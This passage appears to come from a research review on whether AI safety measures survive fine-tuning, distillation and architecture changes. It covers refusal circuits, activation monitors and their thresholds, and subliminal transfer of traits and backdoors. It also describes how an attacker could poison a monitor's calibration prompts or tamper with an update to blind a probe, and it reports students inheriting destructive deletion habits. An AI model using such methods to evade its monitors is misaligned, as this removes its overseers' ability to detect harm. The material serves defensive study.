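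Most of the gain on Llama-2-7B-Chat didn't require rotating the weights. Freezing the most safety-relevant weights without rotation already cut the success rate to 9.2%, with slightly better maths accuracy (40.4%). Rotation made more difference to a Llama-2-7B model that Kim and colleagues had safety-tuned themselves, where freezing 10% gave a success rate of 34.0% without rotation and 14.7% with it. It is unclear how much freezing contributes once the weights are rotated, because freezing 1% worked as well as freezing 10%, and the main ablation doesn't include a rotated model with nothing frozen.

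Kim and colleagues also measured how selective the protection was. In the original coordinates, the frozen weights covered 32% of the activation energy (the summed squares of the activations) on safety examples and 29% on maths examples, a ratio of 1.12. The rotation raised these shares to 53% and 36%, a ratio of 1.48. Safety and maths are therefore easier to separate in the new coordinates, but they still overlap heavily.

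### Circuit anchors and rewards for safe outputs

A developer can also reward safe outputs during fine-tuning instead of constraining the weights. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026) compared such a reward with a penalty on internal features during self-training, in which a model improves its reasoning through reinforcement learning on material it generates itself. After 500 steps without any safety measure, three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters refused roughly 70–75% of harmful requests, down from 96–99%.

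The anchor protects a "safety circuit", the features that contribute most to refusals. To find it, Liu and colleagues multiplied each feature's activation by its effect on the probability of refusing, and kept the features that scored highly on three sets of harmful prompts. These made up less than 2% of all features. Switching them off in the Llama model cut its refusal rate on prompts from a fourth set from 96.2% to 48.7%, while changing the same number of random features had no systematic effect. During self-training, a penalty keeps the circuit's activations close to their original values.

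With the anchor, the refusal rate stayed above 95% and reasoning improved about as much as without it. The alternative, a reward model that penalised unsafe outputs, prevented only part of the decline in refusals and slowed the gains in reasoning. In a longer test of 5,000 steps, Gemma-2-2B's refusal rate ended at 95.8% with the anchor and 61.2% with no safety measure, and the reasoning scores were almost equal.

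The comparison favours the anchor because Liu and colleagues measured safety by the refusal rate, and the anchor preserves the features that produce refusals. A reward for safe outputs also permits safe, helpful answers that aren't refusals, as in OpenAI's safe completions, but the refusal rate would count these as failures. Liu and colleagues also tried only one reward model, and a better one might have improved the results.

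Anchoring refusals also has a drawback, since the anchored models refused up to 18% of ordinary harmless instructions. The strength of the penalty is unclear, because the paper gives it as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another, and its test of different strengths shows a refusal rate of only about 90% at 0.5.

Liu and colleagues prove that refusals can't change much if the circuit's activations barely change. The proof assumes that the probability of refusing depends almost entirely on the circuit, but the Llama model still refused almost half of harmful requests with the circuit switched off. Other features must therefore contribute to refusals, and the anchor doesn't protect those.

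### Activation monitors after an update

A probe depends on the activations of the model it was trained on, so fine-tuning can make the monitor inaccurate even if the model's refusals survive. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations and personal information, and to distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that only sound unsafe. Duan then updated the models in up to 12 ways and tested the unchanged probes on the new activations. With six layers and five versions of each probe, this gave 2,520 test cells.

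| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantization (five methods) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| LoRA on a 4-bit model | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Unlike fine-tuning, quantization is meant to reproduce the original computation, so it is not surprising that the probes mostly still worked after quantization. Whether the LoRA matrices were added at run time or merged into the weights made almost no difference, which suggests that the effect of fine-tuning on the probes came from the weight change itself.

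The probes for personal information were the most fragile. Across all updates, they had large drops in 57% of cells, compared with 8% for the probes that separated unsafe requests from safe ones that sound similar. This may be partly because some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal information from text. But safety fine-tuning did little damage to the most stable probes, so training on a behaviour doesn't necessarily ruin the monitor for it.

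The updated models' activations usually still contained the information the probes needed. When Duan trained new probes on these models, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Retraining requires labelled examples, but Duan also found a repair that doesn't. The developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fits a matrix A that maps each new activation vector h back to the old one. The old probe then takes A·h as its input instead of h.

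In a smaller set of 216 cells, 111 needed repair, and this method repaired all of them. The standard was lenient, since a probe counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or exceeded 0.70. Typical results were much better. The probes for personal information returned to an AUROC between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

### Alarm thresholds

An update can also make a monitor's alarm threshold inaccurate without changing its AUROC. Suppose harmless prompts have normally distributed scores and the developer sets the threshold to flag 1% of them. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the monitor flags about 15% of harmless prompts.

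Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found almost this case in practice. They set each probe's threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate on one public model, then applied the probe and threshold unchanged to the model's successor. Between the base and chat versions of Mistral-7B, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC fell by only 0.0058. Across 18 comparisons, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one, but AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, and Duan's criteria wouldn't have flagged any of these probes.

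The most dangerous change occurred in the comparison where false alarms fell. Between two releases of Mistral's chat model, the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%. AUROC barely changed (0.978 before and 0.973 after), so a developer who checked only AUROC would have missed the drop.

Safety training can itself raise a monitor's false-alarm rate. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B for 25 steps on different data and measured this rate at every second layer. At the worst layer, it was 1.6 times the target after training on general instructions and 21 times the target after training on a safety data set.

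The simplest repair is to score a stored set of harmless prompts with the new model and reset the threshold. This brought the false-alarm rate to within 2% of its target in all nine comparisons Shire and Kim tested. It can't restore detection that the probe has really lost. In the Mistral example with the 15% false-alarm rate, the probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts after the reset, down from 39.6% before the update.

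Duan's repair often isn't enough by itself. Shire and Kim mapped the new activations back to the old ones and kept the old threshold. The false-alarm rate was still wrong by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases with one way of fitting the map, and in 13 with a map limited to rotations and reflections. A developer who realigns a probe should therefore also reset its threshold.

The limits on fine-tuning might reduce the need for such repairs, but nobody has tested this directly. Peng and colleagues found that CWAC kept activations on harmful prompts closer to the original than other defences did. That should help a probe recognise harmful prompts, but false alarms occur on harmless prompts, whose activations CWAC doesn't try to preserve.

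The stored prompts also need protection. With 1,000 of them and a 1% target, the threshold allows ten to be flagged, so someone who adds the ten highest-scoring harmful prompts can raise the threshold to those prompts' scores. In Shire and Kim's tests, the monitor then caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. An attacker who controlled the update itself could also make the probe miss one category of harm without setting off checks based on AUROC or on harmless prompts. This worked for one of three categories, in three of five attempts. Checking the probe on a small set of labelled harmful prompts from each category revealed the attack, but Shire and Kim designed that check afterwards and didn't test it against an attacker who knew about it.

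## What a student model inherits through distillation

Developers often distil a large teacher model into a smaller student model that costs less to run. A safeguard in the teacher's weights or activations can reach the student only if it affects the teacher's outputs.

In text-only distillation (also called sequence distillation), the student trains on text that the teacher wrote. In probability-based distillation, it learns to match the probability p_T that the teacher gives each possible next token. The usual loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

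KL = Σ p_T · log(p_T / p_S),

where p_S is the student's probability and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1. A student that gives each 0.5 has a divergence of about 0.37, which falls to 0 once it matches the teacher. Probabilities contain far more information than text, because a written answer shows only which token the teacher happened to pick.

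*A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures* (2026) defines the aim of distillation as keeping the average difference between student and teacher outputs below some ε on a chosen set of inputs. This condition covers only the outputs on those inputs. A student with no safety training of its own should therefore learn to refuse only if the transfer data (the examples it trains on) include refusals. Resistance to tampering shouldn't transfer at all, because it concerns how the weights respond to further training. For example, a student that learns y = 6x from the toy network with weights of 600 and 0.01 need not reproduce that network's sharp curvature.

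Researchers have often tested how distillation affects refusals, but there seems to be no published experiment on tamper resistance that distils a model protected by TAR or SpecDef and then fine-tunes the student. There is some evidence that students don't copy their teachers' internals. *Distilled Circuits* (2025) studied models that continue number sequences. Disrupting the attention heads that find the next number cut the teacher's performance by 35% and the student's by 78%, so the student depended more heavily on a few components. The closest evidence on tamper resistance itself comes from unlearning.

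### Matching a model that never learned the skill

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether perfect outputs are enough to make unlearning last. They pretrained a model of 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, with Korean standing in for a dangerous capability. They also used an oracle, a model with the same architecture trained only on the English. An unlearning method that works on outputs can at best match the oracle.

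Lee and colleagues then trained two students to match the oracle's probabilities on both languages. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. The KL divergence fell almost to zero for both, so both behaved like the oracle. When they fine-tuned all three models on Korean for 500 steps, at several learning rates, the formerly bilingual student relearned it quickly, while the randomly initialized student was about as slow as the oracle. The same thing happened in an arithmetic experiment where multiplication and division were the unwanted skills.

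The toy network shows how two models with identical outputs can differ in this way. Suppose the unwanted skill is y = 6x. When b = 0, the network outputs 0 for any a. One step of gradient descent on the input 1, at a learning rate of 0.01, raises the output to 2.16 if a is 6, but only to 0.0006 if a is 0.1. The network with a = 6 still computes a useful intermediate value, so training only has to reconnect it to the output.

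A real developer has no oracle, so Lee and colleagues replaced it with the bilingual model after ordinary unlearning. They used gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt, which makes the model's predictions on unwanted text as uncertain as possible. They then distilled each unlearned model into a student with random weights, using unlabelled text in both languages. The students learned the unwanted skill much more slowly than their teachers relearned it, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. They were slow because they had never learned the skill before, not because they inherited resistance from their teachers, which had none.

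The teacher still has to unlearn the skill well before distillation. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left 62% accuracy on wanted problems and 6.8% on unwanted ones, compared with 80% and 1.3% for MaxEnt, and distillation gave less protection after RMU than after MaxEnt. Removing the unwanted subject from the transfer data may not replace unlearning. A LessWrong comment on *distillation robustifies unlearning* describes a preliminary experiment in which a student did well on the unwanted data even though the transfer data contained none of it. The wanted and unwanted texts were probably similar enough that the teacher's predictions on the wanted text also taught the student the unwanted text.

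### UNDO: damaging the weights before distillation

Training a student from scratch is expensive. Lee and colleagues therefore developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), in which the student starts as a damaged copy of the unlearned model:

θ_start = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N.

N is random noise of the kind used to initialise a new network, β sets the scale of the noise, and α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of each old weight to discard. Suppose a weight is 0.5 and its noise value is 0.2. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the new weight is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.212. With α = β = 1, nothing of the old model remains. The developer then distils the unlearned model into the damaged copy until the copy reaches 95% of the unlearned model's performance on the wanted tasks or has gone through the pretraining data once.

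More damage gives more resistance but takes longer to repair. For Korean, resistance rose roughly in proportion to α, and even α = 0.2 helped, while the arithmetic experiment needed at least 0.55. The noise scale β mattered much less, and simply shrinking the weights could also work. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance of a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute and labels for 0.01% of the pretraining data. Lee and colleagues measured compute as the number of training steps relative to full retraining, so the percentage leaves out the compute used to train the original model and to run the teacher at each distillation step.

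These results come from very small models and unusually clean tasks. Half of the language model's training data was in the unwanted language, whereas dangerous biology is a tiny part of ordinary training data and overlaps with useful science. In a more realistic test, Lee and colleagues applied UNDO with α = 0.25 to the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2-2B and attacked it in seven ways on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions. UNDO slowed relearning in every configuration, but it also lowered MMLU scores by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off between ability and resistance. Lee and colleagues suspect that they distilled too little, since their transfer data was only 0.015% the size of the original pretraining corpus. A proper test would need a sizeable fraction of the compute used for pretraining.

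### When distillation weakens refusals

Developers often distil into a smaller chat model that already refuses harmful requests, and the training can weaken those refusals.

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters into chat models of 2 to 3 billion from the same families. They used about 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers, formatted either with the model's usual chat template, which has special markers for the user's and the model's turns, or as plain text without the markers. They always tested with the chat template. The table gives attack success rates on the set of harmful requests where each student lost the most safety. The last column gives the rates after fine-tuning on the same data without a teacher.

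| Student and test | Before | Distilled, plain text | Distilled, chat template | Fine-tuned, chat template |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% | 22.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% | 31.9% |

Using the chat template reduced safety more in every row, though it also made the students better at following instructions. For Gemma and Qwen, fine-tuning without a teacher was about as harmful as distillation, so most of their safety loss probably came from further training rather than from the teacher. Llama, however, lost more safety with a teacher than without one.

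Budathoki and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that the student's template is the main cause of the damage. Llama's attack success rate was 13.4% when the student used the chat template and the teacher used plain text, and 11.4% with the formats swapped. Both are close to the original 12.2%. Gemma's large loss likewise appeared only when the student and teacher both used the chat template.

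Adding refusals to the transfer data doesn't always make the student safer. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to OpenAI's o1-mini and trained three chat models on its answers. On 3,150 other prompts, the share that produced unsafe answers rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for Gemma-2-2B and from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3-8B. Llama-3-8B's rise from 12.5% to 13.9% was not statistically significant. The teacher's rate was 3.1%. All three students also became worse at school maths problems.

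Zhang and colleagues blame part of the loss on "boundary" answers, in which o1-mini discussed a sensitive subject carefully instead of refusing. A language model that classified the answers put 33% in this group. A student may learn from such answers to engage with harmful prompts without learning where its teacher would stop. Removing them lowered the rate of unsafe answers for two of the models, although the loss in maths remained. This raises doubts about OpenAI's safe completions, which are similar answers, but the result may not apply to them because Zhang and colleagues trained small students by imitation alone, without a reward for safety.

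Distillation also turns ordinary chat models into reasoning models, by training them on a stronger model's written reasoning. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared such models with their chat counterparts. The distilled models' safety score on a set of adversarial prompts (the share of attacks that failed) was 20%, down from 80% for the chat models. They also found safety losses with other ways of training models to reason, so distillation isn't the only cause.

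A developer can repair some of this damage with safety examples from another model. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), examples from Qwen3-8B improved the safety of a distilled DeepSeek reasoning model by 25.3% but made its reasoning noticeably worse. *ThinkSafe* instead proposes training the model on refusals it wrote itself under a special instruction, which largely preserved its reasoning.

### Subliminal learning

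All the losses described so far fit the idea that students learn what is in the transfer data, or forget what isn't. Subliminal learning is the main apparent exception. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues, in which a model fine-tuned to like owls generated sequences of numbers. Another copy of the same original model, fine-tuned on those numbers, also came to prefer owls, even after the data was filtered. The effect did not appear when the teacher and student came from different original models.

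A short calculation shows why the starting weights matter. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and θ₀ + Δ the teacher's weights after a little training. The teacher's outputs on the transfer data then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how much each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one gradient step towards the teacher's outputs, with learning rate η and a squared-error loss, its weights change by

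δ = η · Jᵀ · J · Δ.

The overlap between this change and the teacher's is Δ · δ = η · ‖JΔ‖², which can't be negative. So the student usually moves towards the teacher's change, and never away from it, whatever the transfer data are about. It may also pick up other behaviour that came with that change. This argument doesn't apply to a student with different starting weights, because its J is different.

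*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) studies a simple case. A network learns to classify handwritten digits but has some extra outputs that play no part in this training. A student with the same starting weights then learns to copy only the extra outputs, on images of random noise. The student never sees a digit or a label, but this still changes the layers it would use to recognise digits.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, October 2026) showed that subliminal learning does not require shared starting weights, although they make a large difference. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* had argued in August 2026 that they are required. Tang and colleagues gave small base models a preference for an animal, had them write numbers, and trained other models on the numbers. For each pairing of teacher and student models, the table gives the share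 of students whose preference exceeded that of every control student, and the typical gain among those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
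| OLMo, different starting weights and data | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

The Pythia models here had 160 million parameters and the OLMo models had 1 billion. Transfer was statistically detectable in every row, but usually tiny between unrelated models. The largest cross-model effects in Pythia often came after long training that also damaged the student's general ability.

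Probability-based distillation worked better across models. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, some with several billion parameters. Much of this transfer occurs because the student is trained on the probability that the teacher gives to "bear", even when the word never appears in the text. When Tang and colleagues removed animal names from the loss, transfer within the same model fell sharply, and transfer from the 160-million-parameter Pythia model to a larger one almost disappeared. Number sequences can also carry a simple signal in how often each number appears. Random numbers that matched the biased teacher's output only in these frequencies kept 40–92% of the effect for Pythia, but only 5–36% for OLMo.

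In *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, one of Lee's group speculates that distilling a deceptive model into a fresh student might produce an honest one, because the student would learn only "what the teacher is pretending to be". This depends on hidden traits not passing between models with different starting weights. Tang and colleagues found that simple preferences can pass between such models, at least weakly, but nobody knows whether a strategy as complex as deception would.

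When the student and teacher start from the same weights, a developer may be able to find an inherited trait without knowing in advance what it is. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) train on several data sets from the same teacher and look for the direction that the resulting weight changes have in common. Strengthening this direction makes the trait easier to see, and projecting it out suppresses the trait. The method recovered animal preferences with almost no effect on other tasks.

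### Unsafe habits in harmless data

Unsafe behaviour can pass to a student model in a similar way to a liking for owls. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to delete files and accounts instead of archiving or suspending them. They then had the model write plans for 400 tasks that didn't call for deletion, and discarded any plan that mentioned a destructive tool or matched one of 25 patterns, such as words beginning with "delet". They trained a fresh copy of Llama on the remaining plans.

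On ambiguous tasks, the student chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The student's rate ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across three training runs. In a simulated environment that carried out the model's commands, the student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 6.4% for the original. Some of the first gap is a general effect of distillation on these short plans, since a student whose teacher had learned only reversible actions also showed an increase. That general effect vanished when the models could investigate before acting, but the effect of the teacher's habit remained. The filter may also have left a clue by removing so many plans. Between 64 and 245 of the 400 survived, compared with nearly all of the controls' plans.

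In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a teacher model's loss of refusals passes to its student. They weakened refusals in two 7-billion-parameter chat models by steering against the refusal direction. They then fine-tuned fresh copies of the original models on the steered models' answers to up to 1,000 harmless prompts. The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests that each model answered unsafely.

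| Steering strength | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| −0.10 | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| −0.15 | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| −0.20 | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| −0.25 | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

The transfer ratio is the student's rise in unsafe answers divided by the teacher's. At the strongest steering setting, it is (60 − 6)/(92 − 4) = 0.61 for Qwen2.5 and (33 − 2)/(97 − 1) = 0.32 for Llama-2. Llama-2's students stayed safe until steering had removed almost all of their teacher's refusals, while Qwen2.5's became less safe much earlier.

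The students trained on unsteered answers remained safe, so fine-tuning on harmless prompts can't by itself explain the loss of safety. But steering may have damaged the teachers in other ways. At the strongest setting, 19% of the Llama-2 teacher's answers to harmful requests were degenerate. König and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with random steering directions, which would show whether the loss is specific to refusal. They used only one automated judge, and every student started from the same original weights as its teacher.

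### SafeSteer: turning steering into trained behaviour

If distillation can pass on weakened refusals from a steered teacher, it should be able to pass on strengthened ones. Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, do this deliberately:

1. Add the refusal direction to the activations of a copy of the model, at one layer and for every token. This copy is the teacher. It refuses nearly everything, including harmless requests.
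2. Have the teacher refuse some harmless requests. At each position, find the tokens whose probability the steering has raised most, measured by log(p_T / p₀), where p₀ is the unsteered model's probability. Keep the 50 tokens that appear most often in these lists.
3. Have the student, which starts as the original model, write its own answers to 100 harmful requests. Train it towards the teacher's probabilities, but only for the 50 chosen tokens.

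For each position in the student's answer, the loss is

L = Σ p_S · log(p_S / p_T),

summed over the 50 tokens. This is the KL divergence with teacher and student swapped and most of the vocabulary left out. Leaving out the rest is meant to protect the model's general abilities, but it also changes where the loss is lowest. A single term reaches its minimum when p_S is p_T/e, or about 37% of the teacher's probability. If the teacher gives a refusal word a probability of 0.8, that term pulls the student towards 0.29, so the student doesn't have to become as certain as its teacher.

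Li and colleagues tested the method on four chat models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Averaged over seven sets of harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from 4.59% to 1.48% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 2.87% to 0.91% for Qwen3-4B. The rate fell less for the Llama models, from 5.26% to 4.06% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 3.75% to 3.54% for Llama-3-8B. Average scores for general ability changed by less than one percentage point.

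The student trained only on harmful requests but still did well on a test of following ordinary instructions, so it didn't copy its teacher's habit of refusing everything. That test would probably miss new refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous, which were the main drawback of steering in *PatchBench*. SafeSteer makes the run-time vector unnecessary, so anyone who runs the model gets the added refusals by default. But the refusals are now ordinary trained behaviour, and nothing in the method is designed to make them withstand fine-tuning.

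### Text alone or probabilities

SafeSteer gives the student access to its teacher's probabilities, which most people who use a hosted model don't have. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, tested how much this matters. They trained teachers to refuse any request containing a trigger, a combination of common words such as "name", "difference" and "many", and to behave normally otherwise. They then distilled them using either number sequences or ordinary instructions, without deliberately including any examples of the triggered refusal. The teachers refused at least 99% of requests with the trigger. The students refused far fewer:

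| Student | Text, numbers | Text, instructions | Probabilities, numbers | Probabilities, instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5% | 3.0% | 9.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.5% | 19.0% |
| Gemma-4B | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 2.0% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 56.5% |

By contrast, when the teachers had trained on a benchmark, the students improved on it whether they learned from the teachers' text or their probabilities. On school science questions, Qwen3-0.6B rose from 50.0% to 56.3% after training only on its teacher's numbers, but fell to 47.4% when the numbers came from a teacher without the benchmark training. Some gains were much less certain. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the same student scored only 1.5 points higher with the benchmark-trained teacher's numbers than with the other teacher's, a difference of three questions out of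 198.

Mansurov and colleagues attribute the difference to how many of the teacher's outputs each property affects. Benchmark training shifts many predictions slightly, while a backdoor changes almost nothing when the trigger is absent. Ordinary refusals also depend on the input, so a student trained only on a teacher's text about harmless subjects should learn little about when to refuse. The high figures in the last column come from the trigger that transferred most easily, and its words were common in the transfer data. Real refusals might therefore transfer less well, even when the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities.

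Zhang and colleagues cite a study, then under review, which found that distilling from a teacher's probabilities harmed safety more than distilling from its text.

### Models distilled without permission

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models without permission. According to Anthropic, they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, including over 13 million by MiniMax and about 150,000 by DeepSeek. The company also said that illicitly distilled models lack necessary safeguards, so dangerous capabilities could spread without the original protections.

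Anthropic published no measurements to support the claim about safeguards, and it has an interest in the matter as a competitor and a supporter of chip export controls. The claim is plausible for the transfer itself. Most of the exchanges concerned coding, reasoning and tool use, which would teach a student little about refusing to help with weapons. Claude's classifiers and other external safeguards wouldn't pass to the student either. But a company that distils another's model can add its own safety training, so the origin of a model's capabilities doesn't determine how safe the released model is.

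Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* reports outside tests of one of the companies' models, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. In April 2026, Yong and colleagues found that it refused fewer requests about chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons than GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5, and they removed its safeguards with about $500 of fine-tuning. Neither finding shows that distillation was the cause, because Moonshot may have done less safety training, and fine-tuning can cheaply remove refusals from open-weight models in general. Isolating the effect would require training the same model with and without Claude's outputs, applying the same safety training to both, and comparing their refusals.

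## What carries over to a different architecture

A developer who adopts a new architecture can keep a written specification and its tests unchanged, because both refer only to prompts and answers. Trained changes to the weights usually don't carry over, because a weight in one network has no counterpart in a network with different parts. The diffusion models in *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) are one exception, because they started from an ordinary Qwen2.5 model's weights and kept its layout.

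It is less clear whether constraints on activations carry over. Two models may represent harmful requests in the same way but in different coordinates. If so, a developer could translate a probe or a steering direction from the old model instead of making a new one. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) tested whether this works between transformers and other architectures.

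### Attention and state-space models

A transformer moves information between tokens by attention. At each token, it compares the current activations with those of the earlier tokens and takes a weighted average of information from them. A state-space model instead keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it as each token arrives. In Mamba, the design behind the 7-billion-parameter model Falcon-Mamba, a layer computes its memory m and output y at token t as

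m_t = exp(Δ_t · A) · m_{t−1} + Δ_t · B_t · x_t

y_t = C_t · m_t + D · x_t,

where x_t is the layer's input. A and D stay fixed after training, while B, C and the step size Δ depend on the input. Suppose A is −1 and B is 1. With Δ = 0.1, the layer keeps about 90% of its old memory and adds 0.1x. With Δ = 2, it keeps about 14% and adds 2x.

A transformer has no step size Δ, so a probe that reads Δ can't be used on one. But layers in both architectures produce outputs, and a developer can compare those.

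### Fitting a rotation between two models

Bosco and Srinivasan ran the same harmful and harmless prompts, up to 250 in all, through two models. They rescaled each coordinate of the activations to a common spread, then looked for the matrix R that brings the source model's activations X_s closest to the target's X_t:

minimise ‖R · X_s − X_t‖ subject to RᵀR = I.

The condition allows R to rotate or reflect the space but not to stretch it. Suppose two prompts produce these activations:

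| Prompt | Source model | Target model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | (3, 4) | (−4, 3) |
| Harmless | (1, −2) | (2, 1) |

A quarter turn maps each activation in the source model to the corresponding activation in the target model. A probe with the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives the two prompts scores of 5 and −1 in the source model. The same probe gives them 0 and 2 when copied unchanged into the target model, so it ranks the harmless prompt higher. Applying the quarter turn to the probe changes its direction to (−0.8, 0.6) and restores the scores of 5 and −1.

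A flexible linear map, which can stretch as well as rotate, could also have matched these two pairs. But it would have fit just as well if the target's activations had been (4, 3) and (5, 3), which point in nearly the same direction, unlike the source's. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, so it fits well only if the two models arrange the prompts similarly. With about 4,000 dimensions and a few hundred prompts, a flexible map has a lot of freedom. Bosco and Srinivasan found that their flexible map could turn even a random source direction into one with cosine similarity 0.515 to the target's own refusal direction.

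Without the rescaling, the rotated refusal direction from Llama-3.1-8B had a cosine similarity of only 0.68 to Falcon-Mamba's own, and the one from Mistral-7B only 0.35. With the rescaling, the similarity was 0.998. The models therefore match only after a rotation and a rescaling of each coordinate, which is a weaker claim than a match after rotation alone.

### How well the harm probe transferred

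A harm probe trained on Llama and rotated into Falcon-Mamba reached an AUROC of 1.00 on new prompts, as did a probe trained on Falcon-Mamba. Bosco and Srinivasan then ran a harder test, leaving each of eight prompt categories out of the training data in turn and testing the probes on it. Both probes averaged 0.95 across the eight categories. They did worst on discrimination, where Falcon-Mamba's own probe scored 0.78 and the Llama probe 0.75.

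Fitting the rotation on mismatched pairs, with a different prompt for each model, lowered the transported probe's AUROC to 0.33, which is worse than guessing. The transfer therefore depends on fitting the right correspondence between the models. However, a rotation can turn any single direction onto any other, and the prompts used to fit this one were either harmful or harmless. Mismatching them would normally break the link between the two models' harmful groups as well as the links between individual prompts. Shuffling the prompts only within each group would show whether the rotation captures anything finer than the split between harmful and harmless.

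*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (Alpman and Altun, 2026) provides better evidence. It used 600 neutral, unlabelled sentences from a reading-comprehension data set to fit rotations between six models. On tasks that depend only on the prompt, such as recognising unsafe requests, the rotated probes kept 94–99.5% of the advantage over chance that the target model's own probes had. More flexible maps fitted the 600 sentences more closely but transferred the probes less well. Five of the models are transformers and the sixth, Qwen3.5-9B, combines attention with a recurrent mechanism, so the study is stronger evidence for transfer between model families than between architectures.

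Bosco and Srinivasan also tested whether the rotated direction controls refusal, by removing it from Falcon-Mamba's activations. The model then complied with harmful requests about as often as when they removed its own refusal direction. Removing a random direction had no such effect. This is stronger evidence of a shared representation than the probe results, because a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use.

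The result was weaker for RWKV-6, a recurrent model with neither attention nor Mamba's update rule. The probe transferred with an AUROC of 1.00, compared with 0.43 for mismatched pairs. But the automated judge found that removing a random direction had more than half the effect of removing the transported one. Human raters found a much larger difference between the two, though they agreed on labels for only 28 answers in one condition and 17 in the other. In Zamba2, which mixes Mamba layers with attention, the transported direction had a large effect at the Mamba outputs and no clear effect at the attention outputs.

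### When a transported detector beats a new one

A developer with plenty of labelled prompts can train a new probe, so Bosco and Srinivasan also tested what happens when labels are scarce. They compared two ways of using 64 labelled prompts on Falcon-Mamba. The first computed a harm direction directly from the prompts. The second used the prompts to fit a flexible map from Llama to Falcon-Mamba, then carried over a direction estimated from Llama's much larger set of labels.

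With the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, the transported direction caught 74.2% of harmful prompts in a category missing from the 64 prompts, and the new one caught 62.8%. This gain of 11.4 percentage points disappeared when the labels covered the kinds of harm in the test. It also came from a single pair of models, and because it used the flexible map, it doesn't depend on the claim about rotations.

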